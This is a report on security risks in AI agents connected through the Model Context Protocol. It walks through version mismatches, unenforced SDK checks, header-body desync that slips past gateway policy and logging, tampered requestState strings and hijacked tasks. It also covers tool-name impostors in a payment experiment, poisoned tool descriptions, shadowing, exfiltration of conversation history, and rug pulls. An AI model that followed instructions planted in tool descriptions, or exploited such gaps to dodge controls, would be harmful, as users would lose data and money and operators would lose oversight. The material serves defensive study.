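# Protocol Mismatches and External Attacks on AI Agents Connected through the Model Context Protocol

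## How the Model Context Protocol connects an agent to outside systems

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for the messages through which AI applications discover and use outside tools and data. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or querying a database, and other software carries them out. The model only takes in and produces text, so the agent needs a connection to other software to act on outside systems. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and it has since become the usual way to make that connection. The way the protocol works leads fairly directly to two kinds of failure, in which components misunderstand one another or an outsider exploits the connection.

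### From separate integrations to a common protocol

Before MCP, developers generally built a separate connection for each outside service they wanted a model to use. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, an early survey of the field by Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), reports that each integration needed its own authentication, data conversion and error handling. In 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which let a model request an outside function in a structured form, and several companies opened plugin stores. But a plugin for one platform did not work on another. Frameworks such as LangChain supplied ready-made interfaces but still left much of the integration work to the developer.

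Connecting ten applications to fifty services separately can require 500 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and service implements the protocol once, for a total of sixty implementations. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* justified the standard on the grounds that every new data source had required its own custom implementation. The designers took some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which did a similar job for code editors and programming languages.

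The drawback of this saving is that unrelated developers write the two ends of an MCP connection, often in different years, and share only the written specification. When one team writes both ends of a connector, both ends rely on the same understanding of the messages.

### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the AI application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It contains the model and one or more clients. A server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through MCP, and each client exchanges messages with one server. A host connected to three servers therefore runs three clients.

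This division has a security purpose. Under the design principles on the Model Context Protocol project's architecture page, the host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the information it needs and cannot see into other servers. The host also manages permissions and the user's consent. The separation between servers therefore depends on how well the host enforces it. Whatever one server returns enters the same conversation that the model uses to write its request to the next server.

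Servers can offer tools, resources, and prompts. A tool is a function that the model can request, such as a search or a database query. A resource is data for the user or the model to use, such as the contents of a file. A prompt here means a reusable template for a message or workflow, such as one a customer-support team might use to keep its replies uniform. Tools matter most for security because they can take actions. In its overview of the specification, the Model Context Protocol project tells developers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution, meaning that a tool may do anything a program can do.

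### One tool call from request to result

In its July 2026 release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project gives a short example of a request that calls a tool named `search` with the word "otters". Suppose a user has asked an assistant to find something about otters, and a connected server offers this tool.

The host's client first sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page, each entry contains a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which formally states the arguments the tool accepts. The page's sample entry is a weather tool, with a one-line description about getting the current weather for a location and a schema that requires one piece of text, the city name or zip code. The entry for the otter search would name the tool `search` and list one argument,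 `q`. The host places these entries in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output.

The model then chooses a tool, since the protocol has no rule for matching requests to tools. It uses the user's words and the tool descriptions to produce a structured request for the tool that seems to fit. The host may ask the user for approval at this point, but the protocol does not guarantee it. The *Tools* page recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. The overview says hosts must obtain explicit consent before any call, but this "must" is in lower case, and by the specification's own convention only capitalized key words are binding. The overview also states that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level, so whether a user sees a confirmation box depends on whoever built the host.

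Once the model has chosen, the client writes the request as a JSON-RPC message. JSON-RPC is a general convention by which one program asks another to run a named procedure, and it predates MCP. The otter request has these parts:

| Part of the message | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | 1 | Lets the client match the response to the request |
| `method` | `tools/call` | Names the operation |
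| `name` | `search` | Names the tool |
| `arguments` | `q` is "otters" | Carries the search term |
| `clientInfo` | `my-app`, version 1.0 | Identifies the client software |

The printed example is abridged. A complete request also states, in its body, the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

The server checks the arguments and runs the search. It may use an index on the same machine or pass the query to another company's service, but these details are not visible to the client. The server may also reply with a request for something it needs from the user first, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. Otherwise, the server returns a response containing the request's `id`, a list of content items (here, presumably, text about otters) and a flag that marks success or failure.

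The host adds this content to the model's context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool. Error messages can reach the model in the same way. For example, if a tool rejects a travel date because it is in the past, the specification recommends that the client pass the explanation to the model so that it can correct the date and try again. A server's error messages are therefore another kind of outside text that the model acts on.

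### A local process or a web address

MCP has two standard ways of carrying these messages. In the first, which the Model Context Protocol specification calls stdio, the client launches the server as a subprocess on the user's machine, and the two exchange messages as lines of text over the subprocess's standard input and output. This does not require a network, but the server ordinarily runs with the same permissions as the application that launched it.

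In the second way, Streamable HTTP, the server is an independent process with a web address and can serve many clients at once. The client sends each message as a separate HTTP request, and the server replies with either a single JSON object or a stream of updates that ends in the result. Messages may pass through gateways, which route, filter or record traffic. The client copies a few facts, including the tool's name, into the HTTP headers so that gateways don't have to open every message. For the otter search, `search` therefore appears in both the header and the body. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page, a server that reads the body must reject a request in which the copies differ.

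Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the specification's page on transports, states that the transport determines only how messages travel, so a message means the same thing on either route. The exposure differs a good deal, though, because a local server can reach the user's files, while a remote one has an address that other people can try to connect to.

### History and use

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses the protocol, MCP originally connected one application, such as Claude Desktop, to a server process on the same machine. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it with software development kits (SDKs), libraries for building clients and servers. Anthropic also supplied prebuilt servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, and Google announced its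 support the following month.

On December 9, 2025, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation. Its founding contributors were Anthropic, Block and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP, which it had owned, to the new foundation that its competitors had helped set up. OpenAI (2025) described the foundation's purpose as neutral stewardship of infrastructure for agents and listed Google, Microsoft, AWS, Bloomberg and Cloudflare among its supporters.

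Each version of the specification has a date for a name. By the Model Context Protocol project's versioning rule, the date marks the last change that broke compatibility with what came before, so a new date is a warning that older software may not cope. There have been five:

- 2024-11-05, the version at launch.
- 2025-03-26, which introduced Streamable HTTP in place of an earlier web transport.
- 2025-06-18, which added a header stating the protocol version.
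- 2025-11-25, which included experimental support for long-running tasks.
- 2026-07-28, the current version, which dropped the opening handshake and made each request self-contained.

The Model Context Protocol project called the last of these its largest revision since launch.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million SDK downloads a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. The protocol's own release post puts the figure for the main SDKs at close to half a billion. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so neither number is a good estimate of users or working connections. Two other figures better indicate actual use. Anthropic lists over 950 servers in its directory for Claude and says that millions of people use them every day. At Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, agents now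 make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries, according to the company's Austin Parker.

### Why outside text can act as an instruction

A language model works on one sequence of text. The host builds that sequence from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. Labels mark which part is which, and training inclines models to give the standing instructions more weight. But the labels are part of the same sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces the ranking. A language model has no separate channel for data, unlike a database, which can receive a query and its data separately and so never run the data as a command.

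*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) states that most models still cannot distinguish preset instructions from user prompts, because they process both as natural language. The paper presents this as background from earlier work and does not test it. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since models often disregard a stray command in a document, but they are not guaranteed to do so.

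*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) observes that the model treats tool descriptions as trusted context, so a malicious description can steer its behavior. If the host withheld the descriptions, the model would have little basis for choosing a tool. The specification tells clients to distrust a tool's annotations, which are hints about its behavior that a server may attach, unless the server is trusted, but clients then have the harder task of deciding which servers to trust.

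Prompt injection is text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. Security writers also describe direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to deceive the model. Indirect prompt injection matters more with MCP, because the text arrives in a web page, a document or a tool description, and the user may never see it.

A related idea from older computer security is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate rights that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. An agent fits this description well because it may hold credentials for the user's mail and calendar while it reads text by people who have no right to either. If a sentence on a web page leads the agent to send the calendar to the page's author, no one has stolen a password, and the agent had permission to take every step. Programs without a language model can also be confused deputies. The Model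 Context Protocol project's security guidance puts this problem first in its list of attacks and describes it in proxy servers, which pass requests on to other services.

### Protocol mismatches and external attacks

A protocol mismatch is a disagreement between two connected components about the version, form, meaning or origin of what they exchange. An external attack comes from someone who is neither the agent's user nor its operator and who works through a server, its data or its network address. Either can happen without the other. An outdated client may stop working without any attack, and a server that follows the specification fully can still return harmful text.

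But a mismatch can make an attack much easier, as the otter search shows. Suppose the user's assistant is connected to two servers, one for the company's document archive and one for the public web, and each offers a tool called `search`. The specification allows this because it calls for unique names only within a single server. It recommends that a host combining several lists distinguish the tools, for instance with a prefix for each server, but suppose this host does not. The user asks what the archive holds on otters, the model requests `search`, and the call goes to the web server. This name collision is a mismatch about origin, because the model's request was for one server's tool and the host ran the other's. The only harm here is that the user gets an encyclopedia entry instead of a company report.

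If "otters" were the name of an unannounced product, the same error would have sent a confidential term outside the company. A hostile operator of the second server would receive queries meant for the archive without breaking into anything, and whatever the server sent back would enter the model's context as though it came from the company's own documents. The prefix would prevent the mix-up, as long as the host assigns it. The specification warns against relying on the name a server gives itself, because two servers may use the same name.

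## When connected components disagree about versions and messages

Connected components may use different versions of the protocol, or use the same version but enforce different parts of it. The July 2026 revision made version disagreements likely for a while because it changed how every exchange begins.

### From sessions to self-contained requests

Under the 2025-11-25 version, a client had to open a session before it could search for otters. It sent an `initialize` request with its protocol version, name and capabilities (the optional features it supported). The server replied with the version it had chosen and its own capabilities, and the client confirmed. Over HTTP, the server could also issue a session identifier, which the client had to attach to every later request. The search request could leave out the client's version, name and capabilities because the server had already stored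 them.

This memory was a burden for large services. A busy server usually runs as several copies behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests among them. If one copy held the session, the operator had to keep routing the client to that copy or give all the copies a shared store of sessions. In May 2026 the Model Context Protocol project published a release candidate, a near-final text for developers to try. According to its announcement, the immediate practical benefit was that operators would no longer need to do either.

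The 2026-07-28 version has no handshake and no session identifier. Each request includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities in the `_meta` field, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can check in advance what a server supports by calling `server/discover`, a new method that every server must offer. Applications can still keep state between calls. For example, a shopping server can return a basket number from one tool, and the model can pass that number to the next tool as an ordinary argument.

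The revision also changed how a server requests input during a call, such as confirmation that the user wants to delete three files. Previously, the server sent the client a separate request while the original call stayed open. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead ends the call with a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer. The server may also include a string called `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged, so that a different copy of the server can continue the work.

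Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists these and other differences from the previous version:

| | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | `initialize` handshake | None, though the client may call `server/discover` |
| Version and capabilities | One exchange per session | Stated in every request |
| Session identifier over HTTP | Optional for the server to issue | None |
| Question from the server | Separate request while the call stays open | Result that ends the call, followed by a retry |
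| Response lost over HTTP | Client could resume the stream | Client must send a new request with a new `id` |
| Method and tool name in HTTP headers | Not required | Required |

### When old and new software meet

The project calls versions up to 2025-11-25 legacy and later ones modern. Software that supports both is dual-era. A dual-era server chooses its behavior from the client's first message, so it can serve any client. Of the nine possible pairings, two fail:

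| | Legacy server | Modern server | Dual-era server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy client** | Works | Fails | Works |
| **Modern client** | Fails | Works | Works |
| **Dual-era client** | Works | Works | Works |

When a legacy client connects to a modern server, it sends `initialize`, which the server rejects as an unsupported method. The client has no procedure for switching to a newer version. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) therefore recommends that the server list its supported versions in the error message, since the user may get no other explanation.

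The outcome is less predictable when a modern client connects to a legacy server. The server may reject the request with an error of its own or never answer. It may also process the request under the old rules, because methods such as `tools/call` exist in both eras. In that case neither side reports a problem, even though the server has ignored the version and capabilities stated in the request. For local servers, the project recommends that a modern client call `server/discover` first so that the connection fails predictably.

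A dual-era client must work out whether a server is modern or legacy. On a local connection it calls `server/discover`, and over HTTP it tries a modern request and reads any error. If the modern specification defines the error, the client stays with the modern protocol. It takes any other error as a sign of a legacy server, as it does when a local server sends no reply within a time limit.

This test depends on both sides using the same error numbers, and the project changed some of them late. Earlier drafts of the revision used -32004 for an unsupported version, while the final text uses -32022. A client that follows the final rules could mistake a server that still sends the draft number for a legacy server, and then try a handshake the server does not support. The number for a missing resource changed too, from -32002 to -32602, which servers also use for malformed requests. An old client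 that checks only for -32002 will not recognize that a resource is missing.

Developers do not have to support both eras. The official SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new version on its release day, but installing a new SDK does not necessarily change which version a program uses. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a migration guide for the TypeScript SDK, clients still perform the 2025 handshake by default, and developers have to switch on the newer behavior. A client with the latest library and default settings therefore cannot connect to a server that has dropped the handshake.

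The deprecation period of at least twelve months does not solve this problem, because it covers only features that are marked for removal but still work in the new version. These include Sampling, which lets a server use the client's model, Roots, which lets a client tell a server which folders it may use, and the older web transport from 2024. The 2026-07-28 version removed the handshake and sessions without such a period, so old clients keep working only as long as server operators choose to support them.

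The Agentic AI Foundation notes in its comparison of the two versions that, before this revision, the project had no formal removal policy and could make breaking changes without warning. The project says it does not expect to make another break of this size.

None of these failures requires an attacker. In most cases, a tool stops working, and the error message may not explain why.

### Rules that the SDKs do not enforce

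Even programs that agree on the version can treat the same message differently. Most developers build on an SDK and rely on it to check incoming messages. If the SDK skips a check, so does every client and server built on it, unless the developer adds the check. This is a conformance gap, meaning that the software does not enforce a rule in the specification.

In *MCPGuard*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for these gaps by comparing the two most downloaded official SDKs, Python 1.26.0 and TypeScript 1.29.0, with the 2025-11-25 specification. The specification consists of a machine-readable schema, which lists each message's fields and their permitted values, and prose that describes how clients and servers must behave. Their tool, also called MCPGuard, handles the schema and the prose separately.

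The tool compares each constraint in the schema directly with the corresponding check in the SDK. For example, one field specifies how much weight to give cost when choosing a model, and the schema limits it to a number between 0 and 1. The Python SDK checked only that the value was a number, so it accepted 1001 when the researchers supplied it.

The prose rules need interpretation. MCPGuard collects sentences containing words such as MUST, finds SDK functions that appear relevant, and asks the language model GPT-5.5 three times whether the code omits a required check. One rule forbids a server from questioning the user in a mode the client does not support. The relevant function checked whether the client supported questions at all, but not whether it supported the mode being used.

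The tool then tests each suspected gap from either method. For schema rules, it feeds an invalid value to the real SDK and checks whether the SDK accepts it. For prose rules, it reads the surrounding code and, where it can, runs the forbidden sequence of messages. These tests confirmed 27 of the 44 gaps suspected from the schema checks but only 5 of the 39 suggested by the language model, so the language model's suggestions alone were weak evidence. In one rejected case, the function lacked a check that another layer of the SDK performed. The confirmed findings are much firmer, and the SDKs' developers reproduced them.

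The final count was 13 gaps in Python and 19 in TypeScript. Seven appear in both, so the 32 findings concern 25 distinct rules. Most are mundane. Of the 27 schema gaps, 21 involve the format of a web address, an address template or encoded data. A malformed address is dangerous only when later code displays or fetches it on the assumption that the SDK has already checked it. The true number of gaps may be higher, because the tool found code to examine for only about 70% of the 485 prose rules.

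Existing tests had missed all 32. Both SDKs passed all 42 applicable checks in the official conformance suite and every required check in a separate suite from Yaw Labs. These suites send a running server mostly valid messages, so they seldom test how it handles invalid ones. A test client built on an official SDK may also block a malformed message before it reaches the server.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the gaps existed in working services by probing 32 public servers written in TypeScript, from operators including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. They sent each server three malformed values in separate requests. Two were web addresses in the client's description of itself during the handshake, and all 32 servers accepted both. The third was the address of a resource to read. Eleven servers could not process that kind of request. Of the other 21, 15 rejected the address, five looked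 for the resource and reported that it did not exist, and one accepted the request.

These results fit the idea that the gaps spread through the SDK, but they do not prove it. The researchers note that a probe from outside cannot distinguish a fault in the SDK from one in the server's own code, and they did not establish which SDK version each server ran. Reassuringly, in the third probe most servers caught malformed values that would have been used in an actual operation, presumably because their developers or frameworks had added a check.

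The tests ended by July 10, before the new version came out, and cover only older SDK releases, so they don't show how many gaps the SDKs for the July revision contain. The project no longer lets a proposed change to the standard become final until the official suite has a matching test. Whether this helps with the kind of gaps MCPGuard found depends on how many of the new tests send invalid messages.

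### Inconsistent behavior and repeated execution

The US National Security Agency (NSA) describes a broader version of the same problem in its May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*. The agency reports that MCP implementations vary widely in how they interpret messages and tasks, and that exploitable gaps can open when one component violates another's assumptions. Even a difference in response timing can change the outcome.

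In the NSA's example, a travel assistant receives a request from its user. One agent may connect the request with an earlier email about vacation plans, while another treats it as new. Neither breaks a protocol rule, and better SDK checks would not make them agree, because the difference lies in how a model interprets earlier text. An attacker who can insert text into that history may be able to steer the agent toward an unsafe interpretation. The guidance does not report how often implementations diverge, so MCPGuard's counts are better evidence for the narrower problem of unenforced rules.

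An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is true of running a search but not of paying an invoice. MCP does not itself enforce idempotency, and the NSA also warns that this leaves the responsibility to client developers, who may implement it badly or overlook it.

Suppose a server's tool pays an invoice, but the connection breaks before the response reaches the client. Under the 2025-11-25 version, the client could try to resume the stream and collect the response. Under the current version, the response is lost. The server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as it can, but it has already made the payment. A client that still wants a response must send the request again with a new `id`. The server receives this as a second valid request, so the tool pays again unless it recognizes the invoice.

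The new way of asking questions creates a similar risk. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, explains that the server's code used to pause at the question and continue from there. Now it stops and starts from the beginning on the retry. If a developer reuses old code without restructuring it, anything the code does before the question can happen twice.

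The NSA's guidance predates both changes, which make its point about idempotency more pressing. It recommends that messages carry an expiry time and information for detecting replays, with a cryptographic signature that ties each request to its time and context. These measures would help against an attacker who resends a captured message, but they would not stop an honest client from repeating a payment, because that client would sign the second request properly too. To prevent that, the server needs an identifier that stays the same across attempts, such as an invoice number, and a record of which invoices it has paid.

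### One request with two readings

The July revision also created a new way for components to disagree, because it puts some information in both the body and the headers of an HTTP request, as in the otter search. According to the Model Context Protocol project's proposal for these headers, most gateways and load balancers can already act on headers.

Suppose a company lets a contractor's agent list the tools on a server but not run them. The company enforces this rule at a gateway that reads only headers. A request then arrives with `tools/list` in its `Mcp-Method` header and `tools/call` in its JSON body.

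| Component | Method it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | `tools/list`, from the header | Forwards the request as a permitted listing |
| Server that compares both copies | `tools/list` in the header, `tools/call` in the body | Rejects the request |
| Server that reads only the body | `tools/call`, from the body | Runs the tool |

With the last kind of server, the company's control fails even though the gateway works as configured, because the gateway checks one copy of the method and the server acts on the other. The gateway's log would also record the request as a harmless listing. A limit on the number of tool calls could fail in the same way, since the gateway would not count this request as a call.

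In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn that conflicting values could let attackers bypass security controls, evade monitoring or disguise what a request does. All three work for Akamai, a company that sells protection for web traffic. Their article discusses the release candidate but does not mention that it already required servers to reject requests with conflicting values. The final specification keeps this rule, which also covers requests that lack a required header.

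So the attack works only against a server that breaks the rule or predates it. MCPGuard found that official SDKs had left out other mandatory checks, although it did not test this one, which did not exist in the version it examined. Servers that run only older versions are not required to make the comparison. The project therefore advises gateways that enforce policy through headers to check the stated protocol version and reject requests with an older version or none. Following this advice shuts out legacy clients, so a company that still needs them would have to let the gateway read the request bodies.

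The version header also shows only which version the client claims to use. The gateway's operator has to test separately whether the servers behind it enforce the rule, for instance by sending each one a harmless mismatched request and confirming that it returns an error.

Servers can designate arguments of a tool, such as a customer number or a region, for clients to copy into additional headers. The header and the body can contain the same false value, so the proposal requires the server to check such values against the permissions of the authenticated user. The project is less strict in its release post, where it writes that gateways can "route and authorize on headers directly". This is reasonable for the method and the tool's name if every server behind the gateway compares the copies, but the server must also check a customer number against the user's permissions.

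Headers and bodies can also differ by accident. If a server starts requiring a new header for one of its arguments, a client with an outdated tool list will omit it. The server rejects the call, and the client should fetch the list again and retry. Names with characters that HTTP headers cannot carry need a special encoding, and a server that doesn't decode them before comparing will reject valid requests. Strict checking will therefore sometimes block legitimate work, which may tempt developers to loosen the check.

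### Metadata and state that pass through the client

Zavodchik and colleagues also say the revision removes some older risks. Previously, an attacker who stole a session identifier could impersonate its owner, and a compromised server could interrupt the user with questions at any time. The final specification supports both claims, since it has no protocol-level sessions and lets a server ask for input only in response to a client's request. But much of the information that a session used to hold now travels with each request, and the client can alter it.

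They warn about the `_meta` field, where a client can put almost anything, including a claim to be an administrator. The protocol doesn't sign or verify the field's contents, so a server that grants access because of such a claim is relying on the sender's word. The revision requires every request to include this field, which developers were already using to trace requests across systems.

The final text leaves the field unsigned, so the warning still applies. The Model Context Protocol project's overview describes the client and server names in `_meta` as self-reported and meant for display, logging and debugging. It recommends against using them for security decisions but does not forbid it. A server needs other proof of who is calling, such as an access token, a credential that lets its bearer use a service within a stated scope.

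The `requestState` string raises a harder problem because the server has to rely on it. In an example from the release candidate announcement, a server sends a request to confirm the deletion of three files, along with a string for the client to return with the answer. The string is encoded in Base64, which anyone can decode, and contains the step the server has reached and the names of the files. If a real server trusted such a string, a malicious client could change the step so that the server behaved as though the user had already agreed, or replace the file names with others.

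The equivalent example in the final specification has a placeholder for encrypted and authenticated data instead. A server must treat `requestState` as though an attacker controlled it. If the string affects permissions, data access or application logic, the server must protect it cryptographically so that any change can be detected, and must reject any string that fails this check.

A seal does not prevent someone from copying a valid string and using it again. The specification recommends that the server include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a description of the original request in the string, and check all of them when it comes back. The same user could still submit the string twice before it expires. If a voucher must work only once, the server has to record which vouchers have been redeemed. This protects against both cheating and honest clients that retry after a network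 fault.

Zavodchik and colleagues objected that the specification requires integrity without setting a standard way to achieve it, so each developer has to build the protection. The final specification still offers a choice of methods, but the official Python SDK now supplies a ready-made one. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation page *request_state*, a component of the SDK seals each outgoing string and verifies each one that returns. Developers who use this SDK therefore no longer have to build the most error-prone part themselves. They still have to decide which operations may happen only once, because no library can determine which are safe to repeat.

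### Secrets in headers and abandoned tasks

The option to copy a tool's arguments into headers can expose secrets. If a developer marks an argument that contains a password or an access key for copying, the value becomes visible to every gateway, load balancer and logging system that handles the request. Zavodchik and colleagues describe this as a developer accident, and no attacker has to cause it, but someone who later gets into the logs can use the password or key.

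A client can do little to prevent the leak, because the final specification requires it to copy whatever the server has marked. The Model Context Protocol project's proposal tells developers not to mark passwords, keys, tokens or personal data, and notes that Base64 does not keep data secret. But this too is only a recommendation, and software cannot reliably tell from an argument's name whether its value will be secret, so someone has to review the tools by hand.

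The other warning is about tasks, an optional extension that lets a server answer a call with a task number instead of a result. The client can then disconnect and ask for the result later, which suits long jobs such as analyzing a large dataset. Zavodchik and colleagues point out that starting a task takes almost no computation from the client but may require a great deal from the server. An attacker could start a demanding job and disconnect, and the server would keep working on a result that no one will collect.

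This does not apply to ordinary calls over HTTP, where a disconnection counts as a cancellation. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a June 2026 draft of the extension, the client only states that it can handle tasks, and the server decides for each call whether to create one, so a client cannot force a server into background work. Once a task exists, the draft does little to limit it. The server does not have to set an expiry time, and if the client asks to cancel, the server must acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work.

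An ordinary crash can have the same effect as an attack if the client loses the task number, so the draft recommends that clients save task numbers to permanent storage. The server's operator has to protect against deliberate abuse, and can do so by limiting how many tasks each user may run and how much computing power a task may use.

The Akamai researchers also warn that someone who guesses a task number might take over another user's work. Random numbers make guessing impractical, but a number can still leak, so the server also has to check who is asking. *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, a disclosure by the security company Mindgard, reports that the published extension does not require this check. The proposal behind the extension listed four security points, and the published text omits only the one that tied each task to its authorized user. The official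 conformance suite lists the missing requirement but excludes it from testing, on the grounds that a test of messages cannot verify it. Mindgard thinks the requirement was left out of the extension by accident. Until the project restores it, a server can fully comply with the published extension and still give one user's results to another user who has the task number.

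## Tool names and descriptions that an attacker controls

A server's operator writes the names and descriptions of its tools, and the host generally passes them to the model unchanged. A hostile operator can therefore copy the name of someone else's tool or put instructions for the model in a description, and can change the name or description after the user has approved the server.

### Two tools with the same name

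Honest developers often choose the same tool names. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a survey of 1,470 working servers from the public registries Smithery and Docker MCP Hub. The survey found 775 name collisions, according to tianpan.co's *MCP Server Sprawl* (2026). Thirty-two servers offered a tool called `search`, and `get_user` and `execute_query` each appeared eleven times.

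A host that connects to two such servers has to resolve the conflict. *Tool-space Interference*, a Microsoft Research talk on the same survey, explains that two tools cannot have the same name. Some hosts now resolve such conflicts with the server prefixes that the specification recommends. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI adopted such a change.

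Tool names can collide because a name is plain text, and nothing in a tool's entry proves which server provides it. The client knows which connection each entry came through, but if the host merges several lists and keeps only the names and descriptions, it loses the information it needs to send a call to the right server.

A cryptographic binding would add a signature that only the tool's provider could produce, so a tool with a copied name would fail the signature check. MCP has no standard mechanism for this.

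### The wrong-provider experiment

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) rates the risks of four agent protocols and then tests one of those risks in MCP. In the test scenario, a bank's AI assistant handles payments to merchants. A user asks it to authorize a payment through the bank's approved payment provider.

The assistant's client is connected to two servers, one run by the approved provider and the other by an attacker. Both offer a payment tool with the same name. The attacker's tool returns a convincing approval and leaves a marker so the researchers can tell it ran. The attacker can get a server listed where the client looks for servers, but cannot break into the host, defeat encryption or intercept network traffic.

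The researchers wrote a client that collected the tools from both servers and repeated the same payment task. They varied how it chose between the two tools, and ran 100 trials under each of seven conditions:

| How the client chose | Condition | Payments sent to the attacker, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First match in a fixed configuration | Approved provider listed first | 0 |
| First match in a fixed configuration | Attacker listed first | 100 |
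| First match in a registry-like directory | File order favored the approved provider | 0 |
| First match in a registry-like directory | File order favored the attacker | 100 |
| Best match between task and description | Approved provider's description contained signs of trustworthiness | 0 |
| Best match between task and description | Attacker's description contained them | 100 |
| Best match, with a random choice between equals | Attacker copied the description | 52 |

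Six of the seven rates are 0% or 100% because the rules were deterministic, so a single trial would have given the same result as a hundred. The seventh, 52%, is consistent with a coin toss. The results are therefore better evidence of how the rules behave than of how often the problem occurs. The researchers used their own client, and the experiment does not show how many commercial hosts choose tools in these ways.

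It does show that none of the three rules is safe once a hostile server is present. The order of a list doesn't indicate who is authorized to take a payment, and the attacker writes the text that the best-match rule evaluates. Anbiaee and colleagues propose tying each tool's identity to its provider with certificates or signatures. This would expose an impostor that claims to be the approved provider, but a hostile company can sign its own tools too, so the host would still need to know which provider the bank had approved.

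Choosing a tool by its description becomes less reliable as more impostors copy that description. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took recorded responses from real tools and added impostors that kept the original description but behaved differently. With eight impostors, the better of the description-based methods found the right tool about 11% of the time, the same as picking one of the nine at random. Their own method sends each candidate test queries and compares the responses with a trusted record. It chose correctly in 95.6% of cases, although the test included only tools whose responses differed from those of at least one impostor.

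Copied descriptions seem to be rare among published servers so far. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135. About half completed a connection, and no two of their tool descriptions by different authors were near-duplicates. A sample of that size could easily miss a few impostors, and one would be enough for an attacker targeting a single bank's payments.

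### Instructions in a tool description

In the best-match trials, the model chose the attacker's tool because its description sounded trustworthy. Tool poisoning goes further by putting a prompt injection in the description, so the model receives an instruction along with the explanation of what the tool does. The attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs, because the description is already in the model's context when the model chooses a tool.

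The server's operator controls the tool names and descriptions, and the model receives all of this text, but the user often sees much less of it. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some clients show tool descriptions on a settings page during setup, but users typically do not see the full text when a tool runs.

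The harm can extend to anything in the model's context. In *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes a poisoned tool description that has no visible effect until an ordinary phrase comes up in the conversation. The model then sends the attacker the entire conversation up to that point.

A poisoned description can also change how the model uses tools from other servers, an attack that security writers call shadowing. The malicious server doesn't have to contact the trusted one, because both servers' descriptions are in the model's context and the model carries out the poisoned description's instruction using the trusted server's tools.

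*MCPXKIT* (2025) reports tests of two such attacks. In one, a malicious description altered the behavior of a harmless tool. In the other, a tool's description attracted calls by presenting the tool as the best available. Both succeeded more than 70% of the time. The second is difficult to ban because it needs no hidden command, only exaggerated advertising.

Estimates of how often poisoning occurs in published servers vary widely. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry and found no poisoned descriptions. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports six descriptions with instruction-like content in another registry, mcp.so. Huang and colleagues report that an earlier study by Hasan and colleagues found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers.

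The disagreement is probably partly about what counts as poisoning. One of the six descriptions from mcp.so includes an instruction for the model to mark an email as handled after finishing its current task. This could be an attempt to steer the model or just a developer's idea of a convenient workflow. Every useful description includes instructions on when to use the tool, so an instruction alone does not prove bad intent.

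Kraishan's scanner looked for blatant cases, such as instructions to hide something from the user, and would miss disguised ones. It also scanned published code, but a hostile remote server can send clients a description that appears in no public repository. Finding zero cases is therefore good evidence that crude poisoning is uncommon in the public registry, but we can infer little from it about careful attackers.

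### Changes after approval

Carefully reviewing a tool's description when connecting a server protects the user only until the description changes. The client requests the tool list again later, and the server can return different text. If the change makes the server or tool harmful, it is called a rug pull.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, reports that the protocol gives clients no built-in way to check that a tool is the same one the user approved. A client could check this itself by storing a hash of the approved text, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does, and asking the user again if the hash no longer matches.

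How often users would face such questions depends on how often honest servers change. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one published version in the registry, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared.

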